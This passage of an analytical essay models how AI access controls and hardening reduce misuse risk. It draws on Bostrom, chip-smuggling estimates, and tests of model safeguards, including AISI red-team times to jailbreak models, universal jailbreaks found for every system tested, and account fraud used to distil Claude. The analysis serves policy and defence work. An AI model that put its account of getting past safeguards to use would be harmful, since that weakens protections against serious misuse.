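Uncertainty about a value that all the actors share has a different effect. Suppose p is the same for every actor and is equally likely to be 1% or 0.001%. The chance of an attack is then the average of the chances in the two cases. The next table compares this with a group in which half the actors have a p of 1% and the other half have a p of 0.001%, so the average p is the same in both columns.

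| Capable actors | Half the actors at 1%, half at 0.001% | All at 1% or all at 0.001%, equally likely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 50% |
| 100 | 40% | 32% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 4.8% |

Cutting the number of actors from 1,000 to 100 lowers the risk by 60 percentage points when the actors differ, but by only 19 when they share an unknown p. In the shared case, there is a 50% chance that p is 0.001%. Even 1,000 actors would then have only a 1% chance of success between them, so the control could remove very little risk. If p is instead 1%, saturation limits the effect of the first tenfold cut, as before. The next cut, from 100 to 10, removes 27 points instead of the 54 it would remove if p were certain to be 1%.

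Each tenfold cut in attackers still cuts the expected number of attacks tenfold, because that number depends on p only through its average. Uncertainty about p therefore weakens the case for a control against a single irreversible catastrophe much more than the case for a control against fraud or ransomware.

Much of the uncertainty about AI misuse is shared across attackers. If a model's instructions for growing a virus contain a mistake that beginners can't spot, every beginner who relies on the model makes the same mistake. If an AI agent can defeat the security software that most companies use, everyone with that agent can do it. Adding more attackers doesn't average out an error they all share.

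Astronomers ran into the same problem when they asked why nobody has found aliens. With a best guess for each factor in the Drake equation, the galaxy seems to have so many planets that other civilizations should exist. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) replaces the best guesses with ranges that reflect how little anyone knows, especially about how life starts. After also accounting for the failure to detect aliens so far, it puts the chance that humans are alone in the galaxy between 53% and 99.6%. Even a huge number of planets doesn't make aliens likely if the chance per planet might be tiny for all of them.

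The average wait is also misleading. With 1,000 actors and the same uncertainty about p, it is about 50 years, but the true average is either five weeks or a century. A single year without an attack would make it almost certain that p is the low value, because the chance of such a year is only 0.004% if p is 1%. With ten actors, a year without an attack is likely either way, so it would lower the probability of the high value only from 50% to about 47%. A strong control therefore removes some of the evidence about whether it was needed.

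Actors can also influence one another. A successful attack shows that the method works and may inspire imitators, so attacks come in clusters. For a given expected number of attacks, clustering means more years without an attack. It also makes preventing the first success more important, because that may prevent the imitations too.

### Does it follow that only total control helps?

The best-known argument that a few remaining attackers are enough to make an attack likely comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. He expects that many cities would have been destroyed, because some people would want to do it. He calls these people the "apocalyptic residual", actors who "would act in ways that destroy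 civilization even at high cost to themselves". Their motives might include hatred, delusion, revenge or curiosity.

He argues that although any one person is very unlikely to belong to the residual, some people among billions will. He thinks the residual could plausibly be more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide. This is a guess, though he points out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

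For technologies with which one person could devastate civilisation, Bostrom argues that shrinking the residual, meaning the people who would use them that way, would "do nothing to forestall devastation" unless it shrank to zero. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He is discussing attempts to change people's motives, but the same reasoning seems to apply to a control that keeps the technology from some of these people.

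The conclusion is right if everyone could use the technology and everyone in the residual would soon succeed. Cutting 8,000 such people to 80 would achieve almost nothing, because their p is close to 100% and λ stays far above 1 after any ordinary control. But a control on access limits how many people have the capability, and most of those people don't belong to the residual. If one person in a million does, a group of 100,000 people with access would contain 0.1 members of the residual on average, and the chance of it containing any would be about 10%. Shrinking access from the whole world to 100,000 people takes an R of 80,000. That cut is enormous but far short of total denial, and it would prevent most of the risk even if nobody vetted the 100,000. The chance of an attack would rise gradually as new people gained access.

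Bostrom's argument is also weaker where devastation requires many successful attacks. He suggests that in the nuclear example, someone from the residual might have to act in each of several hundred cities. If a control worked as well on the residual as on everyone else, an R of 10 would leave about 800 of the 8,000, probably still enough for devastation, while an R of 100 would leave about 80, which is too few. Those 80 could still destroy dozens of cities, but the all-or-nothing view puts the threshold in the wrong place.

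Nobody knows how many successes a future technology would need, so Bostrom treats each order of magnitude as roughly equally likely. He estimates that halving the residual would cut this kind of risk by 5% or 10%. His estimate fits a range of three to six orders of magnitude, since halving covers about 0.3 of an order, which is 10% of three orders and 5% of six. On the same reasoning, a tenfold cut would remove 17% to 33% of the risk, and a hundredfold cut 33% to 67%. These reductions are disappointing, given that a hundredfold cut would prevent 99% of expected attacks, but they are much better than nothing.

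He makes another exception for the early years of a dangerous technology, when it might need special equipment and only certain laboratories could use it. Screening their staff more closely could then reduce the risk noticeably and give people time to work on other countermeasures.

A stronger version of the all-or-nothing argument is that any steady leak keeps λ above zero every year, so over enough years an attack becomes practically certain. That follows only if the leak stays steady for ever. Bostrom describes vulnerabilities as opening and closing, and one might close, for example, when protection against the attack becomes affordable. If the dangerous period lasts ten years, the ten-year risk is what counts, and a control with an R of 10 or 100 can reduce it greatly. If the vulnerability never closes, a leaky control only postpones the catastrophe, and whether the control is worthwhile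 depends on the length of the delay.

For vulnerabilities that stay open, Bostrom considers much more drastic measures. In one, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software watches the recordings, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of the world's output. He largely sets aside the system's dangers and leaves open whether the world is vulnerable in his sense. The case for choosing anything this drastic over a leaky control depends heavily on saturation, so it is only as strong as the evidence that λ would stay well above 1 after more modest measures.

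The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, replies that totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalise many members of the residual, and that resisting them would shrink the residual without mass surveillance. His main example is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, a scientist who turns against humanity after Red Guards kill her father, so this is more a hypothesis than a finding. But if he is right, a harsh enough control could create some of the people it is meant to stop. For example, a regime that cut the number of capable actors tenfold but doubled the share of them who wanted to destroy civilisation would lower λ only fivefold.

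## How the value of hardening changes as attackers become fewer

Anyone paying for both a control and hardening needs to know whether one makes the other less valuable. Economists call two measures substitutes if having one lowers the value of the other, and complements if having one raises it.

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats controls and hardening as substitutes, suggesting that strong enough defensive AI could reduce the world's reliance on difficult international measures such as pauses in AI development. This is right for everyday crime, but for a catastrophe that only has to happen once, a control can make hardening more valuable.

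### When harm adds up

For fraud or ransomware, expected harm is N × p × h, where N is the number of actors, p is each actor's chance of success, and h is the damage per success. Hardening that halves p therefore halves expected harm. In the illustrative case of 400 actors and $2 billion of expected harm a year, it saves $1 billion a year. A control with R = 10 leaves 40 actors, so the same hardening saves $100 million. With R = 100, it saves $10 million.

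Hardening also reduces the value of controls. If defenders have already halved p, a control with R = 10 prevents $900 million of harm instead of $1.8 billion.

Hardening that halves p still halves the remaining harm, but when little harm remains, that reduction may be worth less than the hardening costs. A hospital pays about as much to patch its servers against 40 gangs as against 400. If halving p costs an illustrative $300 million a year, it is well worth the money without the control but not with it.

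### When one attack is enough

For a catastrophe that need happen only once, the chance of at least one success in a year is about 1 − e^(−λ). Halving p halves λ, so it lowers that chance by

reduction = e^(−λ/2) − e^(−λ)

| Expected attacks a year (λ) | Chance of at least one | Chance after halving p | Percentage points removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.3% | 0.7 |
| 1 | 63% | 39% | 24 |
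| 0.1 | 9.5% | 4.9% | 4.6 |
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.5 |

Hardening most reduces the chance of at least one attack in a year when the expected number of attacks is neither very high nor very low. If ten attacks are expected a year, halving p still leaves five, so at least one remains almost certain. If one attack is expected every ten years, halving p nearly halves the chance of an attack, but that chance was already small.

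Halving p lowers the chance of a successful attack by at most 25 percentage points, from 75% to 50%, and this largest drop occurs when λ = 2 ln 2, or about 1.4. Let x stand for e^(−λ/2), the chance that nobody succeeds after defenders have halved p. Before hardening, that chance is e^(−λ), or x², so hardening reduces the chance of a successful attack by x − x², or x(1 − x). Since x and 1 − x add up to 1, their product is largest when both are one half, and e^(−λ/2) is one half when λ = 2 ln 2.

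Tightening a control can therefore raise the value of hardening before lowering it. If λ starts at 10, a control that cuts it tenfold makes halving p about 36 times more valuable. Another tenfold cut removes about four-fifths of that value. A tenfold cut makes halving p more valuable only if λ starts above about 3.6, and a hundredfold cut only if λ starts above about 6.8.

Starting from λ = 10, halving p alone removes 0.7 points, a tenfold control alone removes 37, and the two together remove 61, far more than the sum. Starting from λ = 1, they remove 24 and 54 points separately but only 58 together. A government that tried only hardening in the first situation would see almost no change in risk and could easily conclude, wrongly, that hardening has little value.

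The λ at which hardening is most valuable depends on how much the hardening lowers p. It is 1 for a very small reduction and about 2.6 for a tenfold one. The period also matters. At 0.1 attacks a year, or one expected attack per decade, halving p removes 4.6 percentage points over one year but 24 over ten.

If the aim is to delay the catastrophe, the value of hardening keeps rising as attackers become fewer, without peaking. Halving p doubles the average wait for the first success, which adds about five weeks when λ is 10 and ten years when λ is 0.1. The extra years count only if the danger lasts that long and the control holds.

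The analysis so far assumes that λ is known. Suppose instead that it could be anywhere from one attack in a thousand years to a thousand attacks a year, with each order of magnitude equally likely. Averaged over that range, halving p lowers the yearly chance of a successful attack by about 5 percentage points. A control that cuts attacks tenfold shifts the whole range down by one order of magnitude, but halving p still lowers the chance by about 5 points. The control makes hardening more useful if λ was high and less useful if it was low, and these effects cancel. For someone this uncertain, control and hardening are neither substitutes nor complements, so having one is no reason to give up the other.

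### Avoidance, defence and remedy

So far hardening has meant halving p, but defenders can also act on other factors in the equation. Bernardi and colleagues trace harm from AI through five steps. Someone develops a capability, it diffuses to users, somebody uses it harmfully, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has a wider impact. Controls act on development and diffusion, while adaptation acts on the last three steps, so they mainly lower different factors in expected harm.

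| Intervention | Step it acts on | Factor it mainly lowers | Example for an attack on infrastructure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | Development, diffusion | Number of capable actors | Restricting who can use a hacking model |
| Avoidance | Use | Attempts per actor | International agreements to prosecute cyberterrorists |
| Defence | Initial harm | Chance of success | AI that finds and patches flaws |
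| Remedy | Impact | Damage per success | Backup power for hospitals, rehearsed repairs |

The boundaries between these categories are loose. Avoidance includes keeping attackers away from resources they need, which can lower the number of capable actors just as a control does. Whether a measure is a defence or a remedy depends on how success is defined. If success means infecting the first few people, a vaccine developed later is a remedy and lowers h, but if it means causing a pandemic that kills a million people, the same vaccine is a defence and lowers p.

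When harm adds up across attacks, hardening removes the same share of it however many attackers there are, because halving any factor halves the total. For a catastrophe that need happen only once, the number of attackers matters, because with enough of them at least one is likely to succeed even after hardening. Suppose ten attacks a year would each start an outbreak. Halving the number of outbreaks would leave at least one almost certain, but a remedy that stops nearly every outbreak while it is small could prevent a catastrophe.

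Bernardi and colleagues offer the framework to help with brainstorming and don't rank the measures in it. They also doubt that adaptation will happen quickly, since societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

### Threats that a control doesn't touch

The calculations assume that the control and the hardening face the same attackers, but hardening also works against states with their own models, insiders, people who pass the access checks, and criminals who don't need AI. Anterola and colleagues' figures for cybercrime are $500 billion a year without AI and another $67.9 billion added by a public model. Hardening that halved the total would save about $284 billion, or about $253 billion if a control had already cut the added harm tenfold. The control would therefore reduce the value of hardening by 11%, rather than the 90% implied by assuming the same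 attackers. No real programme could halve losses on every route, and the $500 billion already includes spending on defence, but the comparison is still useful because most cybercrime predates the models that a control would restrict.

The effect on catastrophes is smaller but can still be large. As an illustration, if a control cuts the rate of attacks by outsiders from 1 to 0.1 a year, halving p removes 4.6 percentage points from the probability of a catastrophe when outsiders are the only attackers. It removes 8.6 points when insiders and states add another 0.1 attacks a year.

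Accidents have no attacker. Brian Jackson, of the research organisation RAND, bases his case for resilience largely on them in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026). He borrows the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of a "normal accident", in which small failures in a complicated system whose parts depend closely on one another combine in ways that no designer foresaw and spread before anyone understands them. Companies are now connecting AI agents to such systems, including power grids and supply chains. Jackson concludes that prevention alone won't be enough and that societies should prepare for frequent AI incidents.

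Most of his proposals are ordinary precautions. A company can limit how many orders an outside agent can place in an hour, so that a mistaken agent can't order thousands of parts instead of one. A utility can keep the means to run its network by hand. A data centre can set up its systems so that it can shut down one customer's misbehaving system without cutting off the other customers. A household can keep some money in an account that its AI agent can't reach.

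Jackson gives two more reasons for resilience that don't depend on the number of attackers. Most resilience measures work without anyone knowing who or what caused an incident, whereas a government must identify an attacker before punishing one. Many also help against other threats. Preparing better for an AI-assisted epidemic helps with natural ones, much as some measures that governments took after the attacks of 11 September 2001 proved useful against dangers unrelated to terrorism.

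Jackson also argues that resilience makes countries more competitive, using a hypothetical example in which a rival gets advanced AI later than the leader but bears 5% lower costs from AI incidents. With illustrative benefits of $100 billion a year and costs of $95 billion, the leader gains $5 billion a year and the rival $9.75 billion, so the rival would make up a five-year head start in a little over five years. The rival catches up this quickly only because costs almost equal benefits. If costs were $10 billion, it would need 900 years. Jackson accepts that resilience matters less when incidents cost little.

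He sets aside scenarios in which AI causes a global catastrophe, though he doesn't deny that they could happen. His argument is therefore strong for harm that adds up, but it barely applies to attacks that need to succeed only once.

### Who pays for hardening

People also do less hardening than would be worthwhile overall, because others share the benefit. A company that secures its network also protects its customers and suppliers, but it pays the whole cost. When one firm's carelessness exposes others, Jackson calls this a "security externality". Firms may also hold back because they expect a less careful partner to let the attacker in anyway. Jackson suggests cooperation between businesses, insurance and government leadership as possible remedies.

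A control can worsen companies' underinvestment in hardening. Suppose, for illustration, that a security upgrade costs a company $1 million and prevents $20 million of expected harm, of which $2 million would fall on the company. The company buys the upgrade. If a control then cuts both amounts of harm tenfold, the upgrade prevents $2 million of harm and is still worth its cost to society, but it saves the company only $200,000, so the company stops paying for it. Governments might therefore need to subsidise or require more hardening after introducing a control, even though hardening has become less valuable.

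In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei says that the filters his company, Anthropic, uses to block help with biological weapons account for close to 5% of the total cost of running some of its models. He worries that competitors could save money by removing theirs.

### The cost of the next tenfold cut

Control and hardening both divide λ, so many combinations of the two can give the same level of safety. If λ starts at 10, a control with R = 100 lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe to about 10%. So does R = 10 with a tenfold cut in p, or R = 20 with a fivefold cut in p.

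The cheapest combination probably includes both controls and hardening, because each gets harder to extend once the easiest attackers have been stopped and the easiest flaws patched. A control with R = 100 has to stop people whom a control with R = 10 could let through, so it needs more inspection and turns away more legitimate users.

Falling training costs also make control harder. Bernardi and colleagues cite estimates that the computing to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. They also note that another company claimed two years later to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing than GPT-3. A control on any fixed level of ability would therefore cover more and more small developers, and Bernardi and colleagues think it might one day extend to individual citizens, which they consider impractical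 and undesirable.

After a first tenfold cut in attackers, modest hardening can be better value than a second. If λ has fallen from 1 to 0.1, another tenfold cut lowers yearly risk by 8.5 percentage points, while halving p lowers it by 4.6. Halving p is therefore better value if it costs less than half as much. This calculation assumes that defenders can buy hardening, although some of it may come only from experience of real attacks.

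### When attack is too cheap to defend against

The main argument against relying on hardening is that some attacks may be so cheap that defenders can't keep up, however much they spend. *Would concentration of power be bad given offense dominant*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this case. Its author expects advanced AI to let people design cheap weapons of enormous power, while the cost of training such an AI keeps falling. Defenders would have to prepare for every such weapon, because an attacker could use whichever one they neglected. Launching two pandemics at once, for example, would be much cheaper than preparing for several. The author concludes that governments must restrict dangerous AI early, because the more widely it spreads, the more intrusive enforcement will have to be, and accepts that this would leave a few governments with a monopoly on the most powerful systems.

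The paper was written in two hours to test ideas, and some of its steps are weak. It claims that spending on defence must grow exponentially as threats multiply, but gives no calculation. Enough hospital beds and vaccine factories for two epidemics at once should cost roughly twice as much as for one, which is expensive but not exponential growth. Some hardening also protects against many threats at once. Clean indoor air, for example, helps against any airborne germ, including those nobody has designed yet.

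There is better evidence that cheap attempts can overwhelm a good defence. *AI and Cheap Weapons* points out that attack drones took out a third of Ukraine's electrical grid in a week, even though only 20% of them survived. If the defenders had halved that share, an attacker who could afford twice as many drones would still have got the same number through. But the attacker was a state at war, which no restriction on public AI models would have stopped.

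Like Hendrycks and colleagues, Amodei expects little from defence in biology, because pathogens spread by themselves. He supports work on early detection, air purification and faster vaccines, but wants much of the protection to come from safeguards on AI models. According to *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, he also thinks future technology could conceivably shift the balance towards defence. He reports that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested language models might already be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas. If AI triples this chance, p, and hardening halves it, p still rises by half.

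Hardening can fail even when p is low, if defenders have done all they can and p is still too high for the number of capable actors. Keeping the yearly chance of catastrophe to 1% requires a p of about one in 100,000 with 1,000 capable actors, and about one in 100 million with a million. Amodei would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes possible, since most disturbed people may lack the patience for months of laboratory work, but he sees a serious risk when the danger is "added up across millions of people and a few years of time". If ten million people had the ability for three years, a p of one in 43 million would give an even chance of an attack.

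Nobody has a good estimate of p. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a millionfold without any noticeable rise in biological attacks, which suggests that cheaper tools don't automatically produce attackers. That is weak evidence, because reading a genome is much easier than making a weapon from one.

The damage per success, h, matters as much. Suppose defenders can't get λ below 0.1 a year. If each success does $1 billion of damage, expected harm is $100 million a year, which wouldn't justify a worldwide system of control. If each success kills ten million people, expected harm is a million deaths a year, and a very costly control could be worthwhile. The damage must also be hard to remedy. An ordinary respiratory virus probably doesn't qualify, because isolation, filters and vaccines can all limit an outbreak.

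Mirror bacteria might be a threat for which hardening neither limits the damage nor makes an attack less likely to succeed. These are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life, and scientists warned in 2024 that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might not recognise them. Air filters in offices would not protect crops. But nobody has made such an organism, and the scientists estimated that it might become possible in ten years to several decades. Hardening does help against ransomware, since backups limit the damage and patches make attacks less likely to succeed, although *AI and Cheap Weapons* is probably right that attackers have the advantage against old, badly patched systems.

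Hardening still helps where the argument holds. If λ starts at 10, a tenfold cut in p is far too little on its own to bring the yearly risk down to 1%, but it lowers the R needed to get there from almost 1,000 to almost 100.

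## How far real controls reduce the number of capable actors

The calculations so far used an R of 10 or 100 because those numbers are easy to work with, but nobody has shown that a control on AI achieves either. Measuring R directly would mean counting how many people could attack with the control in place and how many could without it, and would-be attackers can't be reliably surveyed. The evidence is indirect and comes from tests of how long it takes to defeat a safeguard, partial counts of smuggled chips, experts' forecasts, and sixty years of experience with nuclear weapons.

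### How a breakable safeguard still stops people

An expert can usually get past a model's refusals, but doing so takes time, and attackers differ in how much time they will spend. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) estimate harm on this basis in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. Their attacker is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and they count an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. A safeguard stops the novices who give up before they get what they need.

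Their "uplift model" has three steps. The developer starts with the risk if it never released the assistant. Experts estimate the number of attempts a year (a), the damage per success (D), the share of attackers who put in each amount of time t, written f(t), and the chance of success after that much time, p(t). Then

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral averages the chance of success over attackers who put in different amounts of time. The full expression is the earlier product of attempts, success and damage, with the chance of success broken down by effort.

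Next, the developer repeats the calculation for a world with the assistant. Without safeguards, the assistant saves time, so p(t) rises sooner. To account for safeguards, the developer pays a red team, people playing the attacker, to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and adds the time they need to the time the attack itself takes. Suppose a novice with an unguarded model reaches a 10% chance of success after 30 days. If getting the same answers past the safeguards takes another 60 days, the novice reaches 10% only after 90 days, and anyone who would have quit before then never reaches it.

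In the last step, the developer subtracts the risk without the assistant from the risk with the safeguarded one, which gives the added harm.

Banning accounts complicates the test, because a red team that keeps losing its accounts spends less time looking for weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues therefore add a time penalty for each ban and let the main team keep working. They set the size of the penalty by having a separate team measure how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account.

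The authors admit that some of the model's assumptions are false, although they think a developer can choose assumptions that overstate the risk. One false assumption is that AI helps attackers only by saving them time. Another is that the number of attempts each year is fixed, so safeguards never deter anyone from starting and a famous new AI model never prompts anyone to try.

### How many people would keep going

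Calculating R from this model requires knowing how quickly attackers give up. Suppose an attack takes three months of work with an unguarded AI model, and 1,000 people a year would work that long. With a fast drop-off, half of those still working give up every month. With a slow drop-off, the number still working halves only each time the length of the job doubles, so a few people persist for years.

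| Time the safeguards add (illustrative) | Attackers left, fast drop-off | Attackers left, slow drop-off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3⅓ months | 100 | 470 |
| 6⅔ months | 10 | 310 |
| 27 months | almost none | 100 |

A safeguard that adds six and two-thirds months of work has an R of 100 if attackers give up quickly and about 3 if they don't. Clymer and colleagues leave experts to estimate the distribution of how long attackers persist, and there is very little data on it. Two people who agree on how hard a safeguard is to break can therefore disagree thirtyfold about the factor by which it reduces the number of capable attackers.

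### When someone publishes a way through

The table applies only when every attacker has to find a way past the safeguards alone. If one person finds a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's refusals for almost any harmful request, and posts it online, everyone else can get past the safeguards with almost no effort until the developer fixes the problem.

Clymer and colleagues simulate novices who begin their attempts at random times, and a universal jailbreak that at some point makes the safeguards useless. With the paper's example inputs, risk passes the developer's limit three months after the jailbreak, because attempts already under way still need months of work. A developer that repairs its safeguards or restricts access within a month therefore stays below the limit.

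The paper calls this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and its one-month response time is arbitrary. The simulation also assumes that news of the jailbreak attracts no new attackers. Its reassuring result depends on attacks being slow, so it may apply to growing a virus in a laboratory but not to a cyberattack. AISI's median run on the Zero Energy simulation took about 15 hours, so an attacker with a working jailbreak could finish many such runs before a developer responded.

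For quick attacks, how long safeguards are down can matter more than how strong they are. Suppose safeguards have an R of 100 for eleven months of the year and fail completely for one month. Attacks then run at 1% of their unguarded rate for eleven months and at the full rate for one, which averages about 9%, so R for the year is about 11. Making the safeguards ten times stronger in the eleven working months would raise R only to about 12, while shortening the failure to three days would raise it to about 55.

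### Tests of safeguards

The best measurements come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), whose testers pose as attackers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. The testers needed 10 minutes to get the older model to answer harmful biological questions, using a weakness that was already public. The newer model took them more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new method.

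But AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. Improvement has also been uneven. Simple, widely known methods still worked on some recent models, and the same model could be far weaker against harmful requests outside biology. More capable models weren't noticeably safer in a public competition, where general ability explained only about a tenth of the differences in how well models resisted attack. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much work each company puts into safeguards.

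AISI tested the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that defeating them took about six hours of expert effort. AISI could not verify OpenAI's final fix. Six hours is much longer than 10 minutes, but it hardly suggests that the 40-fold improvement was repeated, although the two tests covered different subjects.

The 40-fold increase is in hours, so it is not a value of R. In the illustrative table, seven extra hours would add about a day to a three-month job, which would stop 2% or 3% of attackers even with a fast drop-off. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than its experts. If a novice working full time needed a hundred times as long, the safeguards would add about four months, and R would be about 16 with a fast drop-off and a little over 2 with a slow one. Nobody has published how long novices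 take, so the most careful measurement of any AI control is compatible with an R anywhere from about 1 to about 16.

Open-weight models resist misuse much less, because users can easily remove their safeguards. The AI Security Institute finds that the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed models on hacking, so safeguards on closed models keep their full effect only for that long.

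### Smuggled chips

The estimates for chip export controls are wider still. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist (2025) estimate that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. They relied on news reports and other partial evidence. The median is about a tenth of the 1.3 million leading Nvidia chips that the four largest American cloud companies bought that year, according to Nvidia.

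Whether that is a lot depends on how many chips Chinese buyers would have bought without the controls, which nobody knows. If they would have bought one million, to take an illustrative figure, the controls cut the supply of top chips sevenfold at the median smuggling estimate, a hundredfold at the low estimate, and about threefold if smugglers moved 300,000. The cut in computing power was smaller, because Nvidia legally sold China a weaker chip. Washington has also loosened the controls. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its more powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers.

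Prosecutions reveal only a small part of chip smuggling. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case against a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips. Assuming $30,000 per chip, that is about 5,300 chips, or less than 4% of the median estimate of the number smuggled in 2024.

Cutting the supply of chips does not reduce the number of capable actors proportionally. A state that wants to train a frontier model needs tens of thousands of chips, so a sevenfold cut will constrain it. A criminal gang that wants to run a stolen or free model needs a few dozen at most and can probably rent them. The export controls could therefore be fairly effective against the Chinese military and still have an R close to 1 for ransomware.

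### Copied models and false accounts

Theft of weights is rarer, or at least people find out about it less often. Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted the weights on a public forum. In early 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked an older model. Neither theft required breaking into a computer, because the companies had given the models to outsiders. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messages the year before and taken details of its technology, but had not reached the systems where the company builds its models.

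These cases are too few to estimate a rate of theft, but they show that R behaves differently for weight protection than for a refusal filter. A developer can repair a filter, but nobody could get the LLaMA weights back after they leaked, so R for that model fell to 1 permanently.

Developers can also copy a model's abilities without its weights, by training another model on its answers to a very large number of questions. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had done this to its Claude models, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so each of those accounts had got past a control meant to exclude its owner. But the number of accounts isn't enough to calculate the leak rate either, because the number of fraudulent applications Anthropic turned away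 isn't public.

In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme in which individuals prove their identity and companies apply on behalf of their security teams. By April it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Anthropic was more selective with Claude Mythos Preview. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to about a dozen large companies and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software.

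These programmes almost certainly have a higher R than an ordinary public service, but how much higher is a guess. Someone whose identity OpenAI has confirmed can still sell the account or have the password stolen. A list of about 50 organisations is easier to police, but each may have hundreds of staff using the model. There seem to be no public figures on how many false applicants either company has admitted, so the 210-fold cut that Anterola and colleagues assumed remains untested.

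AI may also weaken identity checks. AISI tests whether models could copy themselves across the internet, which includes testing whether they can pass the checks that financial companies run on new customers. The best model's success rate on 11 of these tests, most of which cover other skills, rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by mid-2025. The tests are simplified, and models did better at getting money and computing power than at the later steps. Still, a check that takes a human forger a week to pass may soon take an AI agent an hour. In the model of Clymer and colleagues, fewer attackers would then give up.

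### Forecasts of biological attacks

Another approach is to ask experts to estimate how controls affect overall risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports the largest study of this kind, from 2025. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records in prediction tournaments estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then revised their estimates under different assumptions about AI and controls.

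| Assumption | Median expert's yearly risk | Chance in ten years at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 0.3% | 3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 14% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 12% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, with safeguards and DNA screening | 0.4% | 4% |

The 0.4% should be compared with the 1.25%, not the 1.5%, which comes from a separate question. The last row covers a combination of controls. AI companies keep the weights of their best models closed and protect the models against jailbreaks, and major economies require DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

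The package cuts total risk about threefold, from 1.25% to 0.4%. It cuts the risk that AI adds to the baseline more than ninefold, from 0.95 to 0.1 percentage points, although subtracting one median from another gives only a rough estimate. The ninefold cut matters for deciding whether to require safeguards, while the remaining 0.4% matters for deciding whether society still needs vaccines and clean air. At risks this low, λ is far below 1, so saturation is negligible.

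Most of the baseline probably has nothing to do with AI, since "human-caused" would presumably include laboratory accidents. Even a perfect safeguard on a model would not remove that part. The median expert's estimates therefore limit the safeguard's R to about 5 (1.5% / 0.3%).

These are opinions, and the respondents had already misjudged the pace of AI. Most expected models to match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test only after 2030. The institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 already did so in April 2025. The respondents could still be right about what this ability would lead to, but their error suggests they didn't have a very detailed picture of what models could do.

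Evidence about how much AI helps beginners is mixed. AISI found that non-experts using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, the figure for the AI group would be about 54%. But a plan still has to be carried out, and when Active Site ran a randomised trial in a real laboratory with models from mid-2025, it found no significant benefit. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most of the forecasters responded to the trial by slightly lowering their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028.

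The same forecasters thought that if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, the chance of an outbreak would only double. This suggests that the formula λ = N × p overstates the effect, since it implies that five times as many capable people means five times the risk. The forecasters may think that most newly skilled people have no wish to harm anyone, or that an attack takes more than laboratory skill. If the relationship holds in reverse, a control that cut the number of skilled novices to a fifth would only halve the risk.

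The forecast also assumes that screening works. In 2024, MIT researchers reported that they had sent disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus to 38 DNA suppliers, and 36 had filled them. Taken at face value, this gives screening an R of about 1.06 against someone who knows how to disguise an order. Suppliers were mostly screening voluntarily, and a legal requirement could do better, but the improvement would have to be very large to bring risk close to the baseline.

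### The nuclear record

Nuclear nonproliferation is the best-documented leaky control of a dangerous technology. In March 1963, when four countries had the bomb, President Kennedy said he feared that without successful controls there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. Today there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them.

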